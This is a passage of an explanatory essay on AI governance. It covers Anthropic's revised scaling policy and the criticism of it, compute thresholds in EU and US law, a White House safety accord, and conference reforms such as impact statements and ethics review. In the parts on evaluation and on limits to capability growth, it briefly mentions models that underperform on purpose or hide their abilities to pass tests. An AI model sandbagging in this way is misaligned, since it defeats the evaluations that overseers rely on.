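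Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the change. First, the company had found it hard to tell when a model had crossed a threshold. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but these results did not prove the models dangerous. It supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were ambiguous, partly because more powerful models were available by the time such studies ended. Second, governments had acted more slowly than the company had hoped and had come to care more about competitiveness. Third, some of the higher safeguards might be impossible for one company to achieve alone. RAND described its top security level as "currently not possible". Anthropic could have defined the higher levels loosely enough to make compliance easy, but it said this would have defeated the purpose of the policy.

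Anthropic also argued that the old policy had partly worked. The policy had led it to build better filters to stop its models from helping with weapons, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted similar frameworks within months. Anthropic has replaced the old commitment with public goals and a risk report every three to six months, with outside review in some circumstances. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive as saying it made no sense to make such commitments alone "if competitors are blazing ahead".

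### Does safety research need frontier models?

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) adds that if careful developers paused while others continued, they "would lose their ability to do safety research". The reasoning seems to be:

1. Some dangerous behaviour appears only in the most capable models.
2. To study it properly, researchers need to examine and retrain those models.
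3. Only the companies that build such models can do this.
4. A company that pauses for long will no longer have one.

The first step is plausible, because a model too weak to detect a test can't show how a stronger one behaves when it does detect one. But plenty of useful work doesn't require the stronger model. Varoquaux and colleagues mention uncertainty and causal reasoning as open problems for models of any size.

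The third step holds mainly because companies limit outside access. They could give outside researchers much deeper access, but Wan and colleagues found that only some even let outsiders evaluate a model before its release. Whether the fourth step holds depends on the length of the pause. A company that stopped training for three months would still have the model it had been studying.

Anthropic writes that the situation it fears "has not yet arisen". Its argument is therefore a forecast, and it could be used to justify matching the pace of the least careful rival. One test of the company's sincerity would be how much of its computing power it gives to safety research, but compute is one of the subjects developers disclose least about.

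The policy does include commitments that depend on competitors. Anthropic says it will aim to follow its recommendations for the industry when it can be confident that other relevant developers are doing the same. This fits the example of the delayed model, in which waiting became feasible once everyone did it. The condition also makes safety depend on transparency, because no company can be confident about what its rivals are doing unless they disclose it.

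### The statement against Anthropic

On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. It says that Anthropic warns of AI that improves itself and escapes human control, "yet races to build it first". It accuses the company of using a reputation for safety to attract investors and staff while it "quietly weakened its safety pledges" and lobbied for rules that suit it. It concludes that Anthropic "is not a safe AI company". More than 1,000 people signed within a week. *'Not a safe AI company'* (Constantin, 2026) notes that the signatories include both safety researchers and people who want AI built as fast as possible.

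Anthropic did weaken its pledges, since a commitment to pause is stronger than a public goal. The charge that it did so "quietly" is less fair, because the company announced the change and explained it at length, although the announcement never used the word "pause". Anthropic also says it must stay at the frontier, which makes the charge of racing harder to deny.

The signatories object that Anthropic alone presents itself as a safety company. That is a reason to discount its advertising, but a regulator can learn little from it about whose models are most dangerous. The statement doesn't claim that Anthropic's rivals are safer or explain what Anthropic should have done while they continued, and the signatories don't agree on a remedy.

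Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Examines Anthropic's IPO Filing and Its AI Narrative* (2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, answered a question about trust by saying the company has always pursued a "race to the top", in which a responsible developer at the frontier raises the standard for everyone. OpenAI and Google DeepMind later adopted frameworks similar to Anthropic's, which supports his claim. But companies can also influence each other to lower standards. The Center for AI Safety's *Department of War, Anthropic, and National Security* describes a cycle in which looser commitments speed up development, and faster development gives companies a reason to loosen them further.

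### What scale offers overseers

Large models do have advantages for governance, and the first is their usefulness. More than a billion people use products built on them, and a rule that prevented useful systems would itself do harm. The IEA estimates that AI could save 13 exajoules of energy in 2035 through better-run factories, grids and other uses. That is nearly four times the electricity it expects all data centres to use in 2030. The estimate assumes that companies overcome the barriers to using AI, and energy companies told the agency that the biggest was a lack of digital skills. A larger model wouldn't fix that, and many of these savings may need only the small, specialised models that Varoquaux and colleagues recommend.

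Scale also makes developers easier to watch. Few companies can afford to train a leading model, and overseeing them is much easier than overseeing thousands of small laboratories. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost all the leading AI chips, and the IEA can follow the construction of the largest AI data centres by satellite. Some lawmakers rely on this visibility when they impose duties on developers of models above a certain size.

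The same concentration conflicts with the aim of dispersing power. Mistral, the French company that came last in the Future of Life Institute's index, told Axios that the index penalised developers who let customers download and adapt their models (*AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, 2026). It added that it is also risky for a few companies to decide in private what is safe for everyone. That point is sound, though Mistral has an obvious interest in making it. Having few developers to watch helps only if officials can see what those developers do and can stop them. If small models keep catching up with large ones, officials who watch only the largest will miss some of the danger.

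### How much of this comes from a research norm?

One can separate the norm from commercial and national rivalry by asking what would continue if researchers stopped rewarding size. The answers in this table are judgements, since nobody has tested them.

| Conflict | What researchers' expectations contribute | What would continue without them |
|---|---|---|
| Energy | Requests for larger experiments | Electricity for commercial products |
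| Neglected problems | More prestige for work on large models | Companies' preference for products with many users |
| Data | Acceptance of huge, poorly documented datasets | Companies' reasons to hide their sources |
| Power | Demands for experiments that universities can't afford | The price of chips and data centres |
| Transparency | Tolerance of results that outsiders can't reproduce | Trade secrets and fear of lawsuits |
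| Pace | Credit for being first to a record | Pressure from customers, investors and governments |

The norm probably matters most for neglected problems and for universities' dependence on companies, because reviewers and hiring committees control much of what academics gain from their work. It matters least for the pace of AI development. Anthropic's reasons for dropping its commitment concern rivals and governments, not conference reviewers. States also compete. The United States, for example, has restricted sales of advanced chips to China.

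The two causes are partly linked. Researchers published the scaling laws that investors used as a forecast, and investors' money then made larger experiments normal. A change in what researchers admire could therefore affect what investors fund, though probably slowly.

Varoquaux and colleagues propose that researchers report the compute, energy and memory their work used, and compare large systems with simple ones. They also propose that reviewers not ask for experiments more expensive than those already in the paper, and that the field count it as progress to get the same performance from fewer resources. These norms would take little effort to adopt and would help students whose reviewers ask for larger models. Their reach is limited, however, because companies don't need reviewers' approval to release models such as xAI's Grok.

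## Do AI laws restrain these norms or build on them?

When European officials decide whether an AI model needs extra oversight, they have to consider its number of parameters, the size of its training data and its training compute, the three quantities in the scaling laws. They also look at benchmark results and the number of users. These criteria come from an annex to the EU's AI Act, whose current wording appears in the law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). To oversee the most capable models, lawmakers largely borrowed the measures developers were already competing on.

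The extra oversight applies to general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, with "high-impact capabilities". The Act defines these as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models. An official therefore has to know the state of the art to apply the law, much as a reviewer does to judge a benchmark paper. A model that qualifies one year may no longer qualify three years later, even though its capabilities have not changed.

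### Three compute thresholds

Comparing capabilities is slow and open to dispute, so lawmakers added thresholds for training compute, which developers can calculate. The official reasoning, in *Recital 111* of the EU AI Act, is that training compute is "one of the relevant approximations for model capabilities".

| Law | Line | What crossing it means | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | More than $10^{25}$ FLOP | Officials presume that the model poses systemic risk | Enforceable since 2 August 2026 |
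| California's SB 53 | More than $10^{26}$ operations | The model counts as a frontier model, and its developer has duties of transparency | Signed in September 2025 |
| New York's RAISE Act | More than $10^{26}$ operations | Much the same as in California | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |

Systemic risk here means widespread harm that the most capable models could cause. A company must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model crossing the EU line, or of learning that it will. Unless the company persuades the Commission that its model is an exception, it must evaluate the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. According to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), the Commission can now demand documents, get access to a model to evaluate it, and order corrective measures. It can also fine a company up to €15 million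 or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

California counts the computing used for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as the first training run, as Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) explains. The EU also counts the computing a developer uses to generate synthetic training data.

Two of the three laws changed in 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the AI Act in July but left the training-compute threshold at $10^{25}$ floating-point operations. The Commission can change the threshold without a new law, and the Act requires it to do so when better algorithms or hardware make that necessary.

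New York's governor signed an amendment to the RAISE Act on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The original version covered models that took more than $10^{26}$ operations and over $100 million of computing, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. The final version keeps the $10^{26}$ threshold, but Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* notes that revenue has replaced compute as the test for a "large frontier developer", which has additional duties.

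California makes a similar distinction. According to a California State Assembly analysis, a frontier developer with less than $500 million in revenue has to produce a less stringent transparency report, and only larger ones need a framework for managing risks. A start-up with rich investors and few customers could therefore train an enormous model and have only the lighter duties. California's legislators write in the bill, available in the Emerging Technology Observatory's *California SB 53* (2025), that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose significant catastrophic risk and require further legislation.

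### One model and two answers

Meta released Llama 3.1 405B in 2024. It has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens. By the usual estimate, where $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ the number of tokens, its training compute was

$$C \approx 6ND = 6 \times (4.05\times10^{11}) \times (1.56\times10^{13}) \approx 3.8\times10^{25}\ \text{FLOP}.$$

That is nearly four times the EU threshold and well under half of California's. With the same number of parameters, Meta could have stayed below the EU threshold by training on fewer than 4.1 trillion tokens, and would have needed more than 41 trillion to cross California's. The estimate covers only pretraining, so a developer near a threshold has to add the compute used in post-training.

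The two answers differ because the legislatures chose different thresholds, and the exact choice is hard to justify. *Recital 111* gives reasons for counting compute but doesn't explain why systemic risk should begin at $10^{25}$ FLOP rather than $10^{26}$.

### The case for counting compute

Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler defend compute thresholds in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) on the grounds that compute tends to rise with capability and risk, it can be quantified, and outsiders can verify it. Developers also know it early, because they have to reserve chips before training starts, whereas they can't run benchmarks until a model exists. The EU relies on that advance knowledge when it asks for early notice, as Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 112* explains.

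Thresholds also spare small developers. Take the university group that spent $4 million on 100 H100 chips, and suppose that each chip sustains $4\times10^{14}$ operations per second. To reach the EU line, the group would need

$$\frac{10^{25}}{100 \times 4\times10^{14}} = 2.5\times10^{8}\ \text{seconds},$$

or nearly eight years. Reaching California's would take 79.

Heim and Koessler see a threshold as a first filter that officials can use to pick which models to look at. They think evaluations should then determine what the developer has to do.

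### The case against

Sara Hooker's *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) called compute thresholds shortsighted, because the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly. It came out a year before her broader essay on the decline of scaling.

One reason it changes is that methods improve. In Patel and Han's experiment, six years of better text and better training recipes were worth about 44 times as much compute, or a factor of about 1.88 a year. If large models improved at the same rate, a developer could match Llama 3.1 405B with only $10^{25}$ FLOP after

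$$\frac{\ln 3.8}{\ln 1.88} \approx 2.1\ \text{years},$$

which would have been around September 2026. The experiment used a budget a million times smaller than the EU threshold, so this is only an illustration. But it shows how two equally capable models could end up on opposite sides of a fixed line because one came later.

How much this matters depends on the danger. Under the EU's relative definition, a model that was among the best in 2024 and is ordinary in 2026 can drop out of the category without the law failing. But knowledge that could help somebody make a biological weapon doesn't become harmless when a better model appears. To keep covering models with such knowledge, officials would have to lower the threshold as methods improved.

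The experts who led the drafting of the EU's code of practice for the most advanced models worry about the opposite error, that the threshold will cover too many models. Companies can follow this voluntary code to show that they comply with the Act. In a statement published with the Future of Life Institute's online copy of the code's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the experts write that they had 5 to 15 companies in mind. They cite estimates that hundreds of models could exceed $10^{25}$ FLOP within a few years, and suggest updating the threshold or adding tests of capability. A fixed threshold can therefore cover too many ordinary large models and still miss unusually capable small ones.

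The count excludes computation spent on answering questions. Running a model takes roughly two operations per parameter per token, so a model with 100 billion parameters uses about $2\times10^{14}$ FLOP to write 1,000 tokens, and about a hundred times as much if it reasons for 100,000 tokens first. Longer reasoning may let the model solve much harder problems, but it doesn't change the model's training compute. Under the European rule, the same computation would count if the developer used the answers to train a model.

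The EU partly remedies this, because the European Commission can also designate models below the threshold. For models that underlie AI agents, the Commission advises that autonomy or tool use can be decisive.

Hooker's objections are strong against judging risk by compute alone, which Heim and Koessler also reject. The objections are weaker against using compute to decide which companies have to answer officials' questions. A company questioned unnecessarily loses some time but can show that its model is harmless.

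### Does a threshold discourage scale?

None of the three laws caps training compute. A developer takes on extra duties when it crosses a threshold, and a model a hundred times larger brings the same duties, so only developers near a threshold have a reason to hold back. By Hoffmann and colleagues' original formula, cutting Llama's compute to just under $10^{25}$ FLOP, with the model and its data shrunk in proportion, would raise the predicted loss by only about 0.03. A company with modest ambitions might accept that to avoid the extra duties, but one competing for the state of the art probably wouldn't. If developers were avoiding the threshold, models should cluster just below it, but companies disclose so little about their training compute that outsiders might not notice.

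The Act also requires companies to document a model's training compute, its known or estimated energy consumption and what they designed it to optimise for. Open-source models are exempt unless they pose systemic risk. Officials can request these records, including the energy figure that the OECD's environmental principle lacks. But the Act sets no limit on energy consumption, and the public can't see the figure.

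The code of practice contains a stronger restraint. Companies that sign it promise to continue developing or releasing a model only if its systemic risks are acceptable. A company that judged the risks unacceptable would have to add safeguards or hold the model back, however little compute it had used. But each company writes its own criteria for acceptable risk and must justify them to the Commission's AI Office, so the strength of the restraint depends on how closely that office examines the justification.

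### Who chooses the tests

Companies whose models pose systemic risk have to evaluate them with methods that reflect the "state of the art". The code uses this phrase differently from leaderboards, to mean the forefront of research, governance and technology. A company therefore complies by using an advanced testing method, whatever its model scores.

The code lets companies choose their tests, such as benchmarks, attacks by testers, or studies of how much the model helps people carry out a harmful task, as long as the method suits the risk. They also have to include open-ended testing for unexpected behaviour. The evaluations must be valid and reproducible, and testers have to guard against a model that underperforms on purpose. The code suggests at least 20 working days for most evaluations.

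Independent evaluators normally have to test the model as well. A company can do without them if it searches early and finds nobody qualified, or if its model is "similarly safe or safer" than one that has already passed or was on the market before the code appeared.

Benchmark scores help decide whether a model qualifies for that second exemption. The new model must score no higher than the older one on tests of general ability and of the particular risk, apart from minor gains that don't materially increase the risk. This reverses the usual incentive, because the developer gains from a low score. It could get one by choosing an insensitive test or by not trying hard to bring out the model's abilities. The code partly guards against this by requiring that companies use up-to-date tests, leave a margin for error and have no other reason to think the new model is riskier.

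The EU has separate rules for uses of AI that it classes as high-risk, such as deciding who gets a loan. Developers of these systems will have to reach an "appropriate level of accuracy" and declare that level, and the metric used to measure it, in the instructions for use. The Commission is to encourage the development of benchmarks for measuring accuracy, according to the Future of Life Institute's copy of Article 15.

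The choice of measure could hide differences in error rates between groups. The loan program described earlier, which wrongly flagged 20% of reliable borrowers in one group and 5% in another, is right about 172 of its 200 applicants. Its developer could truthfully declare an accuracy of 86%, and a bank that read only this figure would not learn of the difference. Technical standards are supposed to help companies comply, but they are late, one reason the EU gave for amending the Act. The accuracy rules now start in December 2027 for uses such as lending and in August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws.

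### When a test wears out

The Act refers to benchmarks only in general. If European lawmakers had written SWE-bench Verified into it in 2024, they would have had to replace it less than two years later, when OpenAI abandoned it as unreliable. As technology changes, the Act requires the Commission to supplement the benchmarks it uses to classify models. Companies that sign the code have to review their safety frameworks at least every 12 months once a model is on the market.

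Somebody still has to notice when a test no longer measures differences between models. The developer will often notice first, as OpenAI did, but it may have a reason not to say so. Suppose an old model and a new one both score 96% on a test of dangerous biological knowledge, and the other 4% of the questions are faulty. The new model may know far more, but the equal scores would help its developer claim the exemption for similarly safe models.

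The Commission can check by running its own tests, since it can now demand access to models, but testing requires experts. The people who led the drafting wanted the AI Office's safety unit to grow to 100 people, and warned that nobody there had the job of following frontier developments.

### Washington's accord and the bills in Congress

The federal government has so far relied on promises. On 29 September 2026, President Trump signed a voluntary accord with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Company representatives met the administration's AI task force on 3 December and agreed on the first deadlines (The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*).

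Each company is to hire an outside auditor by 31 December, before control standards and board reviews are due in January, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026). *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (Faisal, 2026) adds that each company must also form an internal safety team by the end of the year, but faces no penalty for missing the date. The White House has considered making the accord binding, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*.

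Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes three major proposals in Congress, none of which had become law by 4 December. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable when their models' unintended actions harm others. It would also let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow.

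These measures affect research to different degrees. The EU mostly regulates products. Its Act exempts models developed and used only for scientific research, along with most research and testing before a model goes on the market, although a company may have to notify the Commission during training. The MONITOR Act's approval rule would also apply at release. New York's law goes further, because anyone who trains a large enough model becomes a frontier developer, and the law covers models "developed" in the state as well as those used there. The accord could affect research inside the six companies if their safety teams and auditors examine unreleased models. None of these measures would prevent conference reviewers from asking doctoral students for larger experiments.

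Of these measures, only the SAFE AI Act's limit on growth directly targets the pace of progress, which regulators would need a way to measure. A limit based on pretraining loss would have missed the large gain in capability from GPT-4o to o3, because the two models had roughly the same loss. If regulators used benchmark scores, developers would have a reason to keep those scores low, and a model that hid its abilities would appear to comply. Most of the draft's measures would not take effect for 18 months, which would give officials some time to design tests that developers can't easily make their models fail.

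## What have research venues tried, and what did it change?

Conferences can influence academic researchers more directly than these laws, because researchers need their papers accepted. Since 2020 the main machine learning conferences have made authors write about social consequences, sent some papers to ethics reviewers, invited papers that don't need a record score, and restricted the use of AI in writing. Most of these rules take effect after the research is finished, so it is much easier to find out whether they changed the papers than whether they changed the research.

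### Impact statements

In 2020 NeurIPS required every paper to include an impact statement covering good and bad consequences, which didn't count towards the page limit. NeurIPS told authors that reviewers could not reject a paper solely because of its statement, although the call for papers also warned of rejection on ethical grounds. About 9% of submissions had no statement, and those accepted had to include one in the final version.

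Ashurst, Hine and colleagues (2021), in *AI Ethics Statements*, collected the statements from all 1,898 papers accepted by NeurIPS. The average statement was 169 words long, or about seven sentences. The shortest was "Not applicable", and the longest, in OpenAI's paper on GPT-3, was 4,337 words. About 10% of papers effectively opted out, including 25% of theory papers and 1% of papers on the social aspects of machine learning. NeurIPS allowed this for very theoretical work. Statements used synonyms of "positive" 4.6 times on average and synonyms of "negative" 3.6 times. The measure is crude, as Ashurst and colleagues acknowledge, because an author can promise better health care without using any of the words they counted.

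Nanayakkara, Hullman and Diakopoulos (2021), in *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements*, read a random sample of 300 of the statements and sorted them by theme. Efficiency came up in 30%, bias in 24%, privacy in 19%, the environment in 10% and labour in 6%. Some authors mentioned the environment to point out that their method saved energy. Only three of the 300 statements included any recommendation for reducing environmental impact in future.

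The requirement clearly changed what papers said. In Birhane and colleagues' sample of influential earlier papers, 98% mentioned no possible negative effect, while in 2020 about 80% of statements contained at least one synonym of "negative". The two figures come from different methods and kinds of paper, but the gap is too large for those differences to explain all of it. The change also helps explain why so few earlier papers mentioned harms, since many researchers could think of one once they were asked.

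It is much less clear whether the requirement changed any research. NeurIPS announced it when much of the work was already well under way, and the statements mostly describe finished projects. In a survey of 50 researchers, most respondents had spent less than two hours on their statements. Nanayakkara and colleagues thought it was too early to know whether writing a statement had changed anyone's plans, and suggested watching how the statements developed over the following years. NeurIPS dropped the separate section the next year.

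### The checklist

The 2021 organisers said authors wanted more guidance on responsible research and more freedom in how they discussed it. They replaced the statement with a checklist that also covers reproducibility and limitations, among other things. Any discussion of harm now had to fit within the page limit, although authors got one extra page for this and other new requirements.

*FormCoach* (2025) includes the NeurIPS checklist, whose template text tells authors to answer each question with "Yes", "No" or "NA" and add a justification of one or two sentences. If the checklist is missing, the organisers reject the paper without review. But according to NeurIPS's *Main Track Handbook* (2026), answering "no" to some questions is "typically not grounds for rejection". The organisers therefore require the checklist but leave the answers to reviewers, who treat them as one factor among several.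 This leniency is sensible because authors who expected a penalty for admitting a weakness would try to hide it.

Two papers illustrate how little a "Yes" or "No" can convey. In *Bet Imaginatively, not Historically in Independent-Data Sequential Testing*, Xu, Liu and Sutherland (2026) present a method for testing statistical hypotheses as data arrive. Asked whether the paper discusses both positive and negative impacts, they answer "No" and explain that they mention a benefit but no harms. In *Minimax Rates and Spectral Distillation for Tree Ensembles*, Vu and Watson (2026) study a family of prediction methods and a way to make them smaller. They answer "Yes" to the same question, then write that the work is foundational and has "no direct social impacts" apart from possible savings in resources.

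Neither explanation mentions a harm, so "No" is the more accurate answer, though mathematical work of this kind may have few harms to mention. Anyone who counted "Yes" answers to measure how many authors discuss harm would wrongly rank the paper that answered "Yes" above the one that answered "No". Two papers can't show how common this problem is.

*Atomist or Holist?* (2022) reports that CVPR, a leading computer vision conference, adapted the NeurIPS guidelines in 2022 and "strongly encourages" authors to discuss social consequences. Another conference's template, whose text appears in *Tool-Genesis* (2026), a paper about AI agents that build their own tools, requires an impact statement but supplies a sentence that authors may copy word for word. The sentence says the work has many potential consequences, "none which we feel must be specifically highlighted here". Authors can therefore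 comply in a few seconds. Their main reason to think harder is a warning that the statement will be visible if someone later flags the paper for ethics review.

### Ethics review of finished papers

At NeurIPS, a reviewer or area chair can flag a paper that may violate the conference's Code of Ethics. The code covers consent, privacy and fair pay for research participants, and risks such as surveillance, discrimination and environmental damage. NeurIPS's *Evaluations & Datasets 2026 Reviewing Guidelines* (2026) tell reviewers to flag a paper only if it raises an ethical issue and they can't confidently judge how serious the issue is or suggest a remedy. For example, a reviewer should flag a paper if they aren't sure whether the people in its dataset gave consent, but if they notice racist articles in a news dataset and know how the authors should deal with them, they can tell the authors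 without flagging the paper.

Ethics reviewers then comment on the paper, the authors can reply, and the ordinary reviewers take the comments into account. Ethics reviewers can't reject a paper, but in extreme cases the programme chairs can, however good the science is. In 2021 the chairs made several acceptances conditional and rejected one paper on ethical grounds.

The best evidence of what such flags achieve comes from ICLR, which publishes its rejected papers and their reviews. Nishi, Laprevotte and colleagues (2026), in *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review*, searched 47,893 ICLR submissions and found 2,498 with an ethics flag. The yearly number rose from 107 in 2022 to 1,100 in 2026, though the conference also grew. Of the flagged papers, 1,857 were rejected or withdrawn. The team looked for later public versions of these papers, confirmed 446 matches by hand, and compared each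 new version with the old one on the point the reviewer had raised.

| Change on the flagged point | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| None visible | 217 | 48.7% |
| Mainly wording, such as a new paragraph on limitations | 153 | 34.3% |
| Procedures and methods | 57 | 12.8% |
| Mainly procedures, such as consent or access to data | 14 | 3.1% |
| Mainly methods, such as data or experiments | 5 | 1.1% |

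In 83% of the papers, the authors left the research itself unchanged. In the other 76, they took steps such as removing identifying details, adding safety tests or getting approval from an ethics board.

The 83% may include cases where the flag was mistaken, not only cases where authors ignored a valid objection. Nishi and colleagues chose 25 review histories to read closely, and six involved practices the authors had followed all along. The 17% is also an imprecise measure of the flags' influence, because authors may change a method for other reasons.

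A bigger limitation is that nobody knows what happened to the 1,411 rejected or withdrawn papers for which the team confirmed no later version. The share of the 1,857 projects that changed in substance would be 4% (76 projects) if the flags affected none of these papers, and 80% if the authors abandoned or redesigned every one because of a flag. Neither extreme is plausible, but we can't tell from the study where the true figure lies between them. The study also leaves out the 641 flagged papers that were accepted, whose authors had more reason to satisfy the reviewers.

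The review histories may explain why changes don't last. Authors often conceded points while reviewers could still raise their scores, then left the concessions out of the next version. In most of the 25 cases, only one reviewer had raised the ethical concern, and the rest discussed technical matters. Reviewers at the next conference may never hear of the concern. NeurIPS, for example, tells reviewers not to search for a paper's earlier reviews, because those could reveal who wrote the paper.

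Only three of the 25 authors the team invited agreed to an interview. One described peer review as "really about an editorial process", and another compared it to a coin flip. But the first had recruited 5,000 people to relabel the data, so at least one of the three had changed the research considerably, not just the prose.

### Review before the money arrives

Stanford University tried reviewing projects before they started. In the United States, institutional review boards check research on human subjects, but federal rules tell them not to consider the long-range effects of applying what researchers learn. Most AI research at Stanford therefore went ahead without any such review. Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues (2021), in *ESR*, describe the Ethics and Society Review, which they set up to fill the gap. It works as follows:

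1. Researchers who apply for a grant from a large AI institute at the university add a short statement on the project's main risks to society and how its design will reduce them.
2. The institute judges the proposals on merit and passes on those it wants to fund.
3. A panel of professors from fields such as computer science, medicine, philosophy and history reads the statements. It may raise further risks or suggest a collaborator.
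4. The researchers reply, and the exchange continues until the panel makes its recommendation.
5. The institute makes the final decision and releases the money.

For example, a team might build a program to help keep students from dropping out. The program could learn to concentrate on students who are easy to keep and neglect those most at risk. The team could bring in somebody who studies marginalised students and test whether the program works equally well for different groups. This takes little more than some planning if it is done before the project starts, but could mean repeating the whole experiment once the paper is written.

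In the first year the panel reviewed 41 proposals. It went back to the researchers at least once about all the large proposals and 29% of the smaller ones. Of the researchers who answered a survey, 58% said the process had influenced their project's design, and all were willing to go through it again.

The 58% can't be compared directly with the 17% at ICLR, because the first is what researchers said about themselves and the second is what outsiders found in their papers. The people who ran the review also published the results. Outside colleagues conducted the interviews, but researchers who hope for another grant have a reason to answer favorably. Still, the timing and the control over funding give Stanford's process a real advantage. Many funders ask applicants about impact, but *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements* (2021) points out that they usually ask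 about public benefit, so applicants have little incentive to bring up harm. Stanford asked about risks and held back the grant until the conversation was over.

A panel of professors can review 41 proposals a year. It could hardly review the tens of thousands of papers NeurIPS now receives, and it has no leverage over a company that pays for its own research.

### Papers that don't need a record score

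Conferences can also change what they accept as a contribution. In 2025 NeurIPS opened a track for position papers, which argue for a view instead of presenting a new method. Researchers could use it to argue, for instance, that their field relies on poor benchmarks. *Reflecting on the Inaugural NeurIPS Position Paper Track* (NeurIPS, 2025) reports that the track received nearly 700 papers. After withdrawals and initial checks, 496 remained, and the organisers accepted 40, or about 8%, compared with 24.5% in the main track.

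The organisers deliberately accepted few papers so that they could give each one more publicity. They admitted that they turned away excellent work and recommended a higher acceptance rate in future. But the low rate mattered more to authors than the reason for it. In the invented example of the student choosing between projects, benchmark papers brought 0.8 acceptances a year without resubmission. At an 8% acceptance rate, position papers would match that only if the student could write one about every five weeks.

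NeurIPS has also renamed its Datasets and Benchmarks track to Evaluations and Datasets. The track's 2026 reviewing guidelines address several weaknesses that critics have found in benchmarks. Authors can submit an analysis of an existing benchmark's flaws, and "beating a baseline is not required". Those who submit a new dataset have to explain what claims about AI systems it can support and under what assumptions, which amounts to asking for construct validity. A validity study like the one in the student's example now clearly fits the track, though it would still take twelve months to write.

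Authors submitting to the NeurIPS main track now choose a contribution type. *A choice of contribution types at NeurIPS 2026* (NeurIPS, 2026) lists five: General, Theory, Use-Inspired (for work on a specific practical need), Concept & Feasibility, and Negative Results. Reviewers use the same form for all five but interpret the criteria differently. Concept & Feasibility is for very original ideas that one paper can't fully test. The Lagos team, whose new kind of classifier scored 97.9% on its first attempt compared with 98.6% for the old kind, could submit under this type and ask reviewers to give less weight to the score.

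One of the organisers' two examples of this type is capsule networks, which Hooker used to show how unsuitable hardware can hold back an idea. Their examples of a negative result include a proof that several definitions of fairness can't all hold at once. Both pieces of work became well known without the new categories, so they show what the organisers have in mind but not that the categories will help get work accepted that reviewers used to reject. NeurIPS also requires high originality and significance in both types, and expects most authors to choose General.

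To settle this, we would need to know how many authors chose each type and what share of each type reviewers accepted. The announcement gives neither figure because it came before papers were submitted. If few people chose Concept & Feasibility, or reviewers accepted few of those papers, students would be right to keep choosing benchmarks.

### AI-written papers

New categories of paper don't help much if reviewers have no time to read. The organisers of the NeurIPS position track feared that authors who let AI write their papers would leave reviewers to check the results. In 2026, authors could use AI in their research and for light editing, but people had to write the paper, and authors had to attest that they had followed the rule. *AI-Generated Papers in the NeurIPS 2026 Position Paper Track* (NeurIPS, 2026) reports that the organisers checked submissions with Pangram, a commercial program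 that divides a text into passages and estimates whether AI wrote each one. On its standard settings, Pangram flagged at least half the passages in 70.5% of the position papers, up from 28.5% in 2025. In samples from the datasets track, the share of such papers rose from 5.6% to 43.7%. It was zero among 159 papers from a 2022 conference that predated ChatGPT.

The organisers then repeated the test with shorter passages, which flags fewer papers, and rejected 178 submissions, or 18.4% of the total. Most had at least 80% of their passages flagged. A smaller group of 22 had at least half flagged, and their authors had denied using AI or not declared it. Another 123 authors or teams had to produce a version history showing that the ideas predated the AI's edits and that people had checked the text afterwards.

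The organisers tested the detector on ten passages for each permitted kind of editing, and it wrongly flagged none of them. Ten is a small sample, since a detector that wrongly flagged a quarter of such passages would still have about a 6% chance of getting all ten right. The high thresholds offer some protection, because a few wrongly flagged passages would not push a paper over them. They offer less protection if the detector consistently flags one person's style by mistake.

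NeurIPS checked authors' declarations against independent evidence, which conferences rarely do, and found strong evidence that nearly a third of the submissions broke a rule their authors had promised to follow. Authors had more to gain from a false answer here than on the checklist, where answering "No" usually carries no penalty, so this rate can't be applied to checklist answers. But the result is a reason not to treat a completed form as proof of what the researchers did. The demand for version histories also means that authors who use AI heavily now have to keep records as they write.

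### Reporting compute and energy

Of all these reforms, disclosure of computing power bears most directly on the scale norm. The best-known proposal is *Green AI* (2019), by Roy Schwartz, Jesse Dodge, Noah Smith and Oren Etzioni. They wanted researchers to report the computation behind each result, and reviewers to value efficiency alongside accuracy. They summarised the cost of a result $R$ as

$$\text{Cost}(R) \propto E \cdot D \cdot H,$$

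where $E$ is the cost of processing one example, $D$ the size of the training set and $H$ the number of experiments the researchers ran to find good settings. A paper usually presents the final model, so readers can often work out the first two. $H$ is easier to leave out. If the Lyon team trained 200 versions of its digit classifier and published the best, a reader who saw only the last run would underestimate the cost by a factor of 200.

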